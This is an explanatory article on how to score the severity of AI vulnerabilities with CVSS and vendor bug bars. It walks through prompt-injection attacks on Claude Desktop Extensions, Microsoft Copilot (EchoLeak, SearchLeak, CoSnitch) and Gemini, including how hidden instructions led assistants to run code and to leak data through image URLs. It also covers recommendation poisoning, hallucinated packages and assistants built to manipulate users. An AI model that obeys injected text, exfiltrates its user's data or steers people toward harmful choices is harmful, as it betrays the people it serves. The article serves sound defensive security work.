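# Rating the severity of AI vulnerabilities when the harm depends on the user

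## How severity ratings work for ordinary software

A severity rating is a number or a word, such as "Critical", that indicates how much damage a security weakness could do. Software companies and their customers use these ratings to decide what to fix first. The rating schemes were developed for ordinary program code, and they fit AI systems less well. In one case from February 2026, two competent parties rated the same AI failure at opposite ends of the scale.

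*Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes the security company LayerX's test of Claude Desktop Extensions, add-ons that let Anthropic's assistant Claude use programs and files on a person's computer. The researchers created a Google Calendar event named "Task Management" containing instructions to download code from a public repository and run it. A user then asked Claude to check the latest calendar events and "take care of it". Claude passed the event's instructions to an extension that can execute commands, and the code ran with full privileges on the machine without a confirmation prompt.

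LayerX's principal researcher, Roy Paz, scored the weakness 10.0 out of 10, but Anthropic declined to fix it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, the company replied that the problem "falls outside our current threat model", because the attack works only on someone who has deliberately installed these tools and allowed them to run without prompts. On that view, there is no vulnerability to rate. CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) found that neither outside analysts nor Anthropic disputed the facts. The argument was about who is responsible for the outcome.

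### What a rating is for

In computer security, a vulnerability is a weakness in a product that lets someone violate one of three security guarantees. These are confidentiality (only authorised people can read the data), integrity (nobody can alter the data without permission) and availability (the system keeps working for the people who need it). A spreadsheet that adds up a column wrongly has a bug, but the bug is a vulnerability only if an attacker can use it to break one of these guarantees. For AI systems, the wider term "flaw" covers any unwanted behaviour, whether or not it breaks a guarantee.

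Most publicly known vulnerabilities receive an identifier in a catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Organisations known as CNAs, many of them software vendors, assign the identifiers and usually supply a first severity score. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) then adds its own scores and other data. There is a separate dispute about whether an AI failure can get a CVE identifier.

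The rating matters because there are far more vulnerabilities than anyone can fix at once. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) counts 40,009 CVEs published by the NVD in 2024, over 38% more than the year before, and describes an analysis team of 21 people falling badly behind. Companies therefore patch the highest-rated problems first. Many also attach repair deadlines to severity levels, and bounty programs, which pay outside researchers for reports, commonly pay more for a higher rating. A vendor can also require its developers to act on the rating. Microsoft, for instance, requires its teams to triage and fix the bugs they find in fuzz testing (feeding a program malformed input to see what breaks) according to the company's severity table.

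Severity ratings are not very reliable, even for ordinary software. Jafarikhah and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Wunder and others in which 68% of participants changed their ratings when they assessed the same vulnerabilities a second time. Some of the disagreement over AI failures therefore reflects the normal noise in severity ratings rather than anything specific to AI.

### The CVSS formula

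The dominant scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the US non-profit FIRST maintains. Version 3.1 sorts its metrics into three groups. Base metrics describe the vulnerability itself and assume a reasonable worst case. Temporal metrics adjust for things that change over time, such as whether working attack code is available. Environmental metrics let a customer adjust for its own network. Vendors typically publish only the Base score, and FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* urges customers to refine it before acting on it.

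There are eight Base metrics. The weights below come from FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document*.

| Metric | What the rater decides | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How close the attacker must get | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
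| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 (0.68 and 0.5 for Low and High if Scope is Changed) |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether a person other than the attacker must take part | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the damage reaches components under a different security authority | Unchanged or Changed; this selects the equation |
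| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability (C, I, A) | How large the loss is, for each guarantee separately | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

A "security authority" is any mechanism that controls access, such as an operating system, an application, or a sandbox. If a fault in one program lets an attacker damage something that a different security authority protects, Scope is Changed.

The score is a sum of two parts, one for how bad the result is and one for how easy the attack is:

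- Impact sub-score: ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)
- Impact = 6.42 × ISS if Scope is Unchanged, or 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵ if it is Changed
- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- Base score = Impact + Exploitability, multiplied by 1.08 if Scope is Changed, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. If Impact is zero or less, the score is 0.

An attack scores 7.5 if it comes over the network, has low complexity, needs no privileges and no help from a user, leaves Scope unchanged, and exposes confidential data without altering anything or stopping the service. ISS is 1 − 0.44 = 0.56, so Impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The sum is 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5. If the only difference is that a user has to do something first, the last factor drops from 0.85 to 0.62, Exploitability falls to 2.84, and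 the sum of 6.43 rounds up to 6.5.

FIRST rates scores from 0.1 to 3.9 as Low, 4.0 to 6.9 as Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as High and 9.0 to 10 as Critical, so the user's involvement moves this vulnerability from High to Medium. User involvement can lower a score by at most about one point, since the example already has the highest possible values for the other three exploitability metrics. The deduction is the same for a single careless click as for an administrator installing a program, because UI has only two values in version 3.1 and neither expresses how likely the person is to cooperate.

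Publishers are supposed to give the metric values with the score, in a vector string. It pairs each metric's abbreviation with the initial of its value, so the string for the first version of the example includes "AV:N/AC:L", for a network attack of low complexity. The string is often more useful than the score, because a reader who disagrees with a rating can see which judgement to dispute.

The scores are less precise than their decimals suggest. FIRST's working group first sorted real vulnerabilities into severity levels, then worked with Deloitte & Touche to fit an equation to those levels, accepting errors of up to half a point. According to FIRST, a combination that the experts considered High could score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3.

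The formula also helps explain the dispute over the calendar event. In version 3.1, a score of 10.0 requires a network attack, low complexity, no privileges, no user interaction and a changed Scope. LayerX called the attack "zero-click", meaning that the victim doesn't have to do anything, although the victim did type a request to Claude. A stricter rater could count that request as user interaction. With total loss of all three guarantees, the score would then be 9.6, which is still Critical. If the rater also doubted that the attack works every time, and so set Attack Complexity to High, the score would be 8.3.

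Anthropic's point about permissions would not lower the score either, since FIRST tells raters to assume whatever configuration the attack requires. Nothing in CVSS would put the calendar attack near the bottom of the scale. The disagreement arises before scoring starts, over whether the vendor had promised that the product would prevent this attack.

### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST released the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* in November 2023. Two of its changes are directly relevant to AI systems. The first replaces the old "Required" value for user interaction with two values, Passive and Active. Passive covers limited, involuntary interaction, such as visiting a website that an attacker has altered. Active covers specific, conscious steps, such as importing a file in a particular way or clicking past a security warning.

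The other change concerns where the damage occurs. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*, a summary of the revision, lists Scope as retired. Raters now rate the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any "subsequent systems" affected. An attack that reaches a company's mail server through a chat assistant would appear in both sets. Physical injury to people affects the score only if the customer enters it among the Environmental metrics. A vendor can flag a safety risk in a supplementary field, but this doesn't change the score.

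A new metric, Attack Requirements, separates obstacles that happen to exist in a deployment from defences built on purpose. Its main example is a race condition, where the attacker has to act within a brief window and may need several attempts. In version 3.1, that kind of difficulty was part of Attack Complexity.

Version 4.0 also drops the simple equation. FIRST grouped about 15 million possible combinations of metrics into 270 sets of similar severity, had experts compare representatives of the sets, and built a lookup table from the resulting order. Small adjustments then separate the combinations within a set. For a network attack that needs no privileges, changing user interaction from None to Passive moves the vulnerability into a less severe set, while Passive and Active share a set and differ only by one of the small adjustments. The scale now records whether the victim triggered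 the attack unknowingly or clicked through a warning, but the distinction has little effect on the score.

### Bug bars

Many vendors also use a bug bar, a table that maps types of vulnerability and their effects to severity levels. An engineer finds the row that fits and reads off the level, without calculating a score. The best-known public example is Microsoft's *SDL Security Bug Bar (Sample)*, an illustration for other companies to adapt. It is part of the Security Development Lifecycle, the development rules Microsoft has made mandatory across the company since 2004. The sample has four levels. A server vulnerability is Critical if it lets an anonymous remote attacker run code, Important if it lets an attacker find and read information from anywhere on the system, Moderate if it lets an attacker learn only whether a particular file exists, and Low if it leaks random memory contents.

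For client software, meaning programs that run on a person's own computer, the rating depends largely on whether an attack needs what the sample calls extensive user action. Typing a web address by hand counts as extensive, and so does clicking through a yes/no decision. Previewing an email or opening a local folder is ordinary behaviour and does not count, nor does clicking a link in an email. A vulnerability that lets an attacker run code on the machine is Critical if the attack needs no extensive user action and Important if it does. Microsoft's reason is that attacks that rely on user action spread more slowly than worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine unaided.

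Microsoft notes that this reduction applies only in the rows that mention extensive user action, and that it is not an automatic drop of one level. A vulnerability that gives the attacker extra privileges cannot fall below Important on these grounds. A similar rule covers servers, where a Critical vulnerability may drop to Important if the exploit requires user action.

CVSS and the bug bar can thus treat the same click differently. In CVSS 3.1, a victim following an emailed link counts as user interaction, which lowers the score by up to a point. In the bug bar, the click doesn't lower the rating, because Microsoft regards clicking links as normal behaviour. The bug bar seems more realistic here, but its treatment of warnings seems inconsistent. The sample bug bar states that a warning lowers the severity regardless of its quality or how likely users are to click through it, yet the same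 document includes a test under which a warning should be necessary, explained, actionable and tested. Microsoft's current severity classification for Windows omits this test and still accepts any prompt, so a dialog that nearly everyone dismisses unread lowers a rating as much as one that people stop to consider.

The Windows document also covers attacks that combine a vulnerability with behaviour that Microsoft intended. If the combination lets the attacker achieve a worse result, the rating follows that result, and the fact that the behaviour was intended does not lower it. The rule still requires an actual vulnerability, and Anthropic denied that the calendar case involved one.

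Bug bars vary by product, even within one company. Microsoft ranks many problems in its online services by the sensitivity of the data at stake, from "highly confidential" down to "public", and it has a separate bug bar for AI. Microsoft's *Prioritize security issues*, a training page, advises other organisations to rank problems using their own bug bar. Each bug bar reflects what one vendor has decided to care about, so one company may rate a flaw Important when another company's bug bar doesn't list it.

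### What these schemes take for granted

A vulnerability in Prompty, an open-source Microsoft tool for writing and managing the prompts that developers send to language models, shows when severity ratings work well. CNews' *Новое ИИ-решение Positive Technologies помогло найти критическую уязвимость в проекте Microsoft* (2026) reports that one component of Prompty did not restrict what a template inside a prompt file could reach. An attacker who got an application to process a crafted file could therefore run code with that application's privileges. The vulnerability received the identifier CVE-2026-73299 and a CVSS score of 10. Prompty is an AI product, but the mistake was a conventional one, and the usual rating process handled it without difficulty.

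The defect was in a fixed piece of code, so CNews could list the affected versions, up to 0.1.4 in one series and up to 2.0.0-beta.4 in the other, and anyone could check whether they were running one. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights set during training and from the text it is given, so it has no equivalent faulty line.

Both schemes are also designed for exploits that repeat. In CVSS 3.1, low Attack Complexity means that the attacker "can expect repeatable success", and even High means that the attack will work with enough preparation. When a crash is intermittent and nobody can reproduce it, FIRST advises marking confidence in the report as Unknown, a value for cases where it is doubtful that a fixed Base score applies. This multiplies the score by 0.92, which would lower the worked example's 7.5 to 6.9. CVSS therefore treats an intermittent effect mainly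 as a sign that the report may be wrong, but such effects are normal for a language model, because most products choose each word partly at random.

Another consideration is the security boundary, a separation between users, data or privileges that a vendor promises its product will enforce. The Prompty attack crossed one by turning text in a file into code running on a machine. Vendors and researchers often disagree about where the boundaries are in AI products. Mynavi News' *AIの脆弱性とは何か、Microsoftとセキュリティ研究者の間で論争に* (2026) summarises a dispute over Microsoft's Copilot assistant, in which a researcher got around a ban on uploading certain file types by encoding the files as plain text. Microsoft ruled the researcher's set of reports out of scope. Its possible grounds included that an attack crossed no security boundary or that it affected only the attacker's own environment. Other researchers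 argued that a restriction anyone can evade is a vulnerability, whatever Microsoft calls it.

These ratings also assume that the system determines the impact. FIRST asks raters to score the outcome "most directly and predictably associated with the attack", and it leaves financial loss and danger to life outside the Base score. Impact was fairly simple to score for Prompty, because the harm depended on what the hijacked process could access. It is much harder to score when a chatbot gives someone a false instruction and the harm depends on whether the person follows it. Microsoft's bug bar has a category for deceiving users, called spoofing, but its client rows cover imitations that look identical to a genuine part of the interface, such as a fake login box, and not a wrong answer in a real chat window.

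Finally, a patch is supposed to remove the vulnerability. Microsoft fixed Prompty in versions 0.1.5 and 2.0.0-beta.5, and users who update are safe from that attack. CVSS 3.1 reflects this expectation in its Temporal metrics, which multiply the score by 0.95 when an official fix is available. A vendor can retrain an AI model or filter its inputs, but this usually only makes an attack less likely to succeed, and a reworded version may still work.

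### The main kinds of AI failure

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as instructions. The source may be a web page, an email or, as in LayerX's test, a calendar event. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the content it reads as one stream of text, with no reliable way to separate them. Coker (2026) reported in August, in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, still put prompt injection first in its latest ranking for language-model applications.

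A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, for example to obtain attack instructions the model would normally refuse to give. Jailbreaks are awkward to rate with CVSS, which is designed for attacks on a victim's system. In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the model's own user, and any victims may have no connection to the product.

A model hallucinates when it produces false statements in the same confident form as true ones, for example by describing a court case or software package that does not exist. This flaw can occur without an attacker and does not by itself break a security guarantee. However, an attacker can sometimes exploit it, for instance by publishing a malicious package under a name that models tend to invent.

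An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending mail, editing files or running commands. Some agents ask a person to approve each step and others act alone. This difference greatly affects severity. A prompt injection against a plain chatbot produces misleading text, which harms nobody until a person acts on it. The same injection can make an agent with the right permissions delete files or send them to a stranger before anyone has read anything.

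## When the victim must do something before the attack works

LayerX called its calendar attack "zero-click" even though the victim had typed a request to Claude. The label is debatable because a chat assistant usually does nothing until someone asks it something. If an ordinary request counts as user interaction, hardly any attack on a chat assistant is zero-click. If it doesn't, an attack that works only after the victim makes a request gets the same user-interaction value as a worm that spreads by itself.

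### What the CVSS guidance asks

CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, sets out the definitions for both versions of the metric in *User Interaction*. In version 3.1, the value is Required if a user must "take some action before the vulnerability can be exploited", and None if the exploit works without any user. The action doesn't have to be careless or unusual. Read literally, the definition covers asking an assistant to summarise the morning's email, so an attack that depends on that request should get Required.

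Version 4.0 bases its three values on whether the attack can succeed "solely at the will of the attacker" or needs another user, or a process that a user started. None means that no human other than the attacker takes part. Passive means limited, involuntary interaction with "the vulnerable system and the attacker's payload" (the malicious content), and Active means specific, conscious interaction with them. Behaviour that defeats a protection also counts as Active.

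This wording suits a malicious document, because the person who opens it interacts with the vulnerable program and the payload in one action. With an AI assistant, the person may interact only with the assistant, which then fetches the payload itself, sometimes from a message the person has never opened.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented example is EchoLeak, which the research team Aim Labs found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats, then adding what it finds to the model's prompt. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an outsider could exploit this. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions worded as if they were meant for the recipient. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with genuine documents. It follows the email's instructions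 and puts sensitive details in the web address of an image in its answer. The chat window loads the image automatically, which sends the details to the attacker's server. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

In the EchoLeak attack, the victim only has to ask Copilot a question. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls the attack zero-click because it doesn't rely on "any specific victim behavior". The word "specific" matters because the attack still requires the victim to use Copilot. Reddy and Gujral explicitly assume that the victim will do so at least occasionally. The Next Web later dropped this assumption and reported that EchoLeak needed no user interaction at all.

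Aim Labs' attack required the victim to ask Copilot a question, but the team designed it so that many different questions would work. Copilot retrieves an email only if it seems relevant to the question, and Ravia notes that guessing an employee's likely questions in advance gives a fairly poor retrieval rate. The team instead wrote one long email that repeated the instructions under headings such as employee onboarding, HR questions and leave of absence. Copilot then retrieved it for questions on various topics, although Ravia doesn't report how often.

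### Why EchoLeak has two scores

Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 (Critical), and the NVD scored it 7.5 (High). The record in GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, contains both version 3.1 vectors. Both describe a network attack of low complexity that needs no privileges or user interaction, causes a High loss of confidentiality and does not affect availability. Microsoft sets Scope to Changed and Integrity to Low, while the NVD sets Scope to Unchanged and Integrity to None.

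The NVD's vector is identical to the first worked example in the previous section, so its score of 7.5 is correct. Microsoft's also checks out:

- ISS = 1 − (0.44 × 0.78 × 1) = 0.657
- Impact = 7.52 × (0.657 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.657 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.72
- Exploitability = 3.89, the same as for the NVD
- Base score = 1.08 × (4.72 + 3.89), which rounds to 9.3

Changing only Scope in the NVD's vector raises the score to 8.6, changing only Integrity raises it to 8.2, and changing both raises it to 9.3. Microsoft evidently judged that the damage extended to something under a different security authority and that the attacker could alter some data as well as read it. Neither Microsoft nor the NVD gave its reasons in the record.

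Microsoft and the NVD both chose None for user interaction, so their scores differ for other reasons. If they had counted the employee's question as an action, Microsoft's score would have dropped to 8.2, from Critical to High, and the NVD's to 6.5, from High to Medium. The literal wording of version 3.1 supports those lower scores, but neither rater applied it that way.

### How small interface changes add or remove a click

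In the first working version of EchoLeak, Copilot's answer contained a link, and the data leaked only if the employee clicked it. Aim Labs then replaced the link with an image, which a browser loads without a click. This failed at first because Copilot's web page accepted images only from a list of approved sites. The researchers found a way around the list through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but the victim would have had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. A similar route through Microsoft Teams needed no invitation, which made the attack zero-click.

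In all these versions, the underlying weakness was that Copilot obeyed instructions in a stranger's email. The user interaction value depended on how the chat window displayed links and images and on which sites Microsoft had approved. If Aim Labs had stopped at the link, it would have reported a one-click attack, and Microsoft could reasonably have rated user interaction as Required. Such a rating partly reflects how long the researchers kept improving the attack. It can also fall without any fix to the model's behaviour, for example if the vendor stops images from loading automatically.

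In 2026 the data-security company Varonis published three attacks that start with a link instead of an email. *Reprompt* (January 2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Copilot. A web address can include text for Copilot's input box, and Copilot ran that text as soon as the page opened. The victim only had to click a link to a genuine Microsoft site. The attacker's server could then keep sending Copilot new instructions, even after the victim closed the tab.

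Varonis distinguishes Reprompt from EchoLeak by noting that Reprompt needs no prompt from the user. Aim Labs had called EchoLeak zero-click because it needs no click. Both descriptions are accurate, but Varonis left out the click that Reprompt needs, and Aim Labs left out the typed question that EchoLeak needs. Under version 3.1, both count as "some action", and the metric gives no basis for treating either as smaller.

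*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes the June attack, which used the same technique against the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. One click made Copilot search the victim's mailbox and put what it found in the address of an image. Copilot was designed to neutralise such images, but only after it had finished writing its answer, when the browser had already loaded the image. The request went out through Bing, which was on the list of approved sites.

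The August attack, CoSnitch, is the clearest case of an interface detail changing what the victim has to do. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) reports that the usual setting in the web address only filled in Copilot Personal's input box, so the victim would still have had to press Enter. Adding a second, undocumented setting made Copilot submit the prompt when the page loaded, before the victim could read the attacker's text and decide against sending it.

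Varonis calls CoSnitch a one-click flaw, yet describes the automatic submission as requiring "no click, no confirmation, no user action". The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) similarly refers to prompts that run without the user's consent. The victim chose to open a link, but not to send a prompt. CVSS version 3.1 can't express this difference, because User Interaction is rated Required whether the victim only opens the link or must also send the prompt.

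### What the raters published

| Vulnerability | What the victim does | Microsoft's UI value and score | NVD's UI value and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (June 2025) | Asks Copilot a question | None, 9.3 | None, 7.5 |
| CVE-2026-42827 (May 2026) | Not stated in the record | Required, 6.5 | None, 7.5 |
| SearchLeak, CVE-2026-42824 (June 2026) | Clicks a link | Required, 6.5 | None, 7.5 |
| CoSnitch, CVE-2026-24301 (August 2026) | Clicks a link | Required, 8.8 | Awaiting analysis in September 2026 |

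For SearchLeak, user interaction is the only metric on which the two raters differ, and Microsoft has the better case. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) has Required in its vector, which matches Taler's account of a victim who must click. (The same advisory labels the flaw Critical, a level that Microsoft assigns under its own scheme.)

The dates may explain why the NVD chose None. According to the change history in CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), Microsoft submitted its vector on 4 June and the NVD added its own on 8 June. The earliest news report of the one-click attack that CVEFeed lists appeared on 15 June. Microsoft's one-sentence public description doesn't mention a link or a click, so the NVD's analysts may have had little to go on besides Microsoft's vector. Microsoft could probably have prevented the disagreement by adding a sentence about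 what the victim has to do.

The change affected what customers read. vuln.today's *Microsoft 365 Copilot CVE-2026-42824* (2026) combines scores from several sources and includes automatically written summaries. The summary written when the score was 6.5 mentioned a user interacting with a crafted payload, but the one written after the score rose to 7.5 left the user out. Under the site's general rules, a High vulnerability requires action within a week and a Medium one within a month. The shorter deadline made no difference here, because Microsoft had already fixed its own service and customers had nothing to install.

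GCVE (2026) shows the same split for CVE-2026-42827, another Copilot vulnerability, from two weeks before SearchLeak. The record doesn't describe the attack, so an outsider can't tell which rater is right. The US cybersecurity agency CISA judged that attackers could automate attacks using CVE-2026-42827 and EchoLeak, but not SearchLeak. This is weak evidence for the NVD's rating of None for CVE-2026-42827 and against its rating of None for SearchLeak.

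User interaction explains less of the difference between these scores than one might expect. In both EchoLeak and SearchLeak, Copilot collected private company data and leaked it through an image request that passed through an approved Microsoft service, but Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 and SearchLeak 6.5. Changing EchoLeak's user interaction to Required would only lower its score to 8.2. The remaining 1.7 points come from Scope and Integrity, which Microsoft rated more severely for EchoLeak. There is no obvious reason for this in either Ravia's or Taler's account.

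CoSnitch is similar. Microsoft rated its impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability as High, according to the vector listed in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24301* (2026), which produces a score of 8.8 despite the required click. Some loss of integrity is plausible, because Varonis also showed that a web page could plant lasting instructions in Copilot's memory. But Varonis doesn't describe any loss of availability, and with no availability impact the score would be 8.1.

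A high impact can offset the deduction for user interaction. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24307* (2026) lists another Copilot vulnerability that Microsoft scored 9.3, the same as EchoLeak. Unlike EchoLeak, it requires user interaction, but its Integrity rating is higher. The scores alone don't show which attack needs the victim to act.

### What the Passive value settles

Version 4.0 helps in some cases, such as CoSnitch, because it no longer puts every kind of user involvement under one value. If the victim has to press Enter on a prompt that the attacker wrote, the value is Active, because the victim knowingly submits the payload. If the page submits the prompt by itself, Passive is a reasonable choice. The SharePoint version of EchoLeak would be Active, because the victim had to accept an invitation.

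A user interaction rating of "None" fits an assistant that automatically processes every email on arrival, though a rater could argue that the employee who turned the feature on started the process.

A click on a link is less clear, and raters could reasonably disagree about whether it is Passive or Active, depending on which source they follow. FIRST's example of Passive interaction is a visit to a website that an attacker has altered, which resembles opening a crafted Copilot link. The security company Finite State interprets Passive as activity that a savvy user could not have spotted and avoided. The SearchLeak link led to a real Microsoft address, which would fool most people, but Taler advises users to check such links for long encoded text, so a careful person might have become suspicious. Under the simpler rule in anpa1200's *Anatomy of a CVSS v4.0 Vector String*, a guide on a personal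 website, any click is Active.

A request for a summary is similarly hard to rate. In the memory attack that Varonis describes, the victim gives Copilot the address of a web page and asks for a summary, and hidden text on the page then changes what Copilot remembers in later chats. Passive seems the better fit, although the victim's specific, conscious request points to Active. The victim believes the page is an ordinary article, just as a visitor to an altered website would, and meant only to read it, not to carry out its instructions.

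EchoLeak is the hardest case because it doesn't exactly fit the definition of either None or Passive. None requires that no human other than the attacker takes part, but the employee has to ask Copilot a question. Passive requires interaction with the attacker's payload, and the employee may never have opened the email that contained it. A rater could still choose Passive by counting Copilot's reading of the email as the employee's own, since Copilot was acting on the employee's request, but the definition doesn't say whether that is allowed.

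Passive still seems the better choice for EchoLeak, because the attacker has to wait for someone to ask a suitable question. Tenable, another security company, gives a routine login as an example of Passive interaction, and asking Copilot about the leave policy is about as routine. The practical argument for None is that the attacker won't wait long in an office where people use Copilot all day, so the lower severity rating that comes with Passive would understate the danger. CVSS doesn't measure how often people do what the attack depends on.

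The score also depends more on the choice between None and Passive than on the choice between Passive and Active. The new values mostly help raters record whether the victim pressed Enter, which hardly changes the score. Raters must still decide for themselves whether asking an assistant a question counts as interaction.

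## When the harm depends on what the user does with the output

In the Copilot attacks, the victim had already taken every action the attack required of them before any data leaked. In other attacks, the AI system produces something false or planted, and harm follows only if a person then believes, runs, forwards or approves it. CVSS has no metric designed for this later action.

### Four cases

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes an attack that a researcher submitted to 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty program for AI systems. The attacker sends an email containing an instruction in white text on a white background, so the recipient can't see it. When the recipient clicks "Summarize this email", Google's assistant Gemini follows the hidden instruction and ends its summary with a warning that someone has compromised the recipient's Gmail password. The warning includes a phone number to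 call, which a scammer answers.

0DIN rated the risk Moderate because the attack "still needs user interaction", although spammers could send it in bulk. The victim has to click the summary button and then make the call. 0DIN didn't estimate how many people would do either. Google responded that it was strengthening its defences and had seen no evidence of real attacks, according to TechBriefly's *How hackers can weaponize Gemini's summary feature* (2025).

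A rater using CVSS 3.1 would have to decide where this exploit ends, although User Interaction is Required either way. If it ends when the false warning appears, the damage is arguably a Low loss of integrity, and a simple network attack that needs a click scores 4.3. If it includes the phone call, and the rater counts only the stolen password, as a High loss of confidentiality, the score is 6.5.

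The second case involves an assistant's memory. Microsoft found companies putting "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores that instruction, it may favour the company weeks later in an unrelated conversation. Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning.

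Microsoft's researchers examined 60 days of links from email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were legitimate businesses, and free tools for making the buttons are available as a marketing aid. Some of the prompts promoted health and financial sites, where a biased recommendation could do serious damage. Microsoft illustrates the danger with a hypothetical finance chief who signs a contract worth millions because of a poisoned recommendation. It doesn't report any case where the technique changed a real purchase, and it notes that the technique works better on some assistants than on others.

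Software developers face a similar problem with packages, the ready-made code they download from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). Anyone can register an unused package name, including one that models tend to invent. In an attack known as slopsquatting, an attacker publishes malware under such a name and waits for developers to install it.

The false answers can be very convincing. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) describes a request for help with "dotenv-vault-lite", a package that has never existed on npm. Of the 17 models in the study, 16 treated the package as real. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.2, supplied an install command, a usage example, a list of options and a security tip. It attributed another nonexistent package to Microsoft when asked about it, which gives a developer less reason to check. The user supplied the false name in both cases, so the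 examples show models failing to correct a mistake rather than making one unprompted.

In the last case, the agent asks the user for permission. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks whether it may send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, but a user who approves the request sends the data they wanted to keep private.

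### A simple model

The number of people that such an attack harms depends on three things:

expected victims = exposures × attack success rate × probability that the user acts

An exposure is one occasion on which the AI system processes the attacker's content for a different person. The attack success rate is the share of exposures in which the system produces the output the attacker wants. The last factor is the share of people who then do what the attack requires, such as calling a phone number or approving a request.

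Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100,000 exposures, the attack works 5% of the time, and 2% of the people who see the result act on it. The attack then produces 5,000 bad outputs and 100 victims. If an agent carries out the instruction without asking anyone, the 2% becomes 100% and there are 5,000 victims, fifty times as many.

In the worked CVSS example, requiring a user lowered the score from 7.5 to 6.5. CVSS points don't measure the number of victims, so there is no exact way to compare a one-point drop with a fiftyfold drop in victims. But an attack that fools 2% of users gets the same deduction as one that fools 90%, even though it harms 45 times fewer people.

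The model counts people rather than losses, so someone who loses their savings counts the same as someone who picks a slightly worse invoicing tool. It also treats the three factors as independent. People who ask an assistant to summarise everything are probably both more exposed to malicious emails and more inclined to believe the summaries. If so, multiplying the averages gives too low a figure.

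Real data on exposures are also scarce. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 prompt injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display. Estimating exposures would also require data on how often assistants read those pages, because one popular page could cause more exposures than thousands that are rarely read.

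### How often people follow bad advice

Several experiments have measured something close to the last factor, and most of the results are far above 2%.

Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, tested a security chatbot on 15 people who were not security professionals. Each participant used the chatbot to set up a work laptop in five tasks, such as choosing a password and configuring a firewall. For the last two tasks, the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give bad advice, such as using a password of three or four characters. Eight participants followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it.

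Participants distrusted the bad chatbot in 17 of the study's 28 trust judgements, but some still did what it recommended. One person who had never configured a firewall followed the instructions with "little confidence in their correctness". A severity rating depends on what people do rather than what they believe, so a survey of trust in AI would underestimate the danger here. But the sample was tiny, and the participants had no internet access, so they couldn't look for an answer elsewhere.

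Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran a randomised trial with 233 people, who considered hypothetical choices with one good option and three harmful ones. Some talked to a neutral assistant and others to an assistant with a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option. In emotional scenarios, such as handling a conflict, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative assistant and 12.8% with the neutral one. In financial scenarios, the figures were 61.4% and 28.3%. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%.)

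People also make bad choices without an attacker, so the last factor should be the difference from the neutral group, which is about 30 percentage points in the emotional scenarios and between 26 and 33 in the financial ones. Using the full 61.4% would attribute to the attack many mistakes that people would have made anyway.

The closest experiment to recommendation poisoning is probably the one in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). In two preregistered studies with 2,012 people in total, participants chose an e-book to keep from a catalogue in which the researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, about what chance would produce. When they used a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2% chose one.

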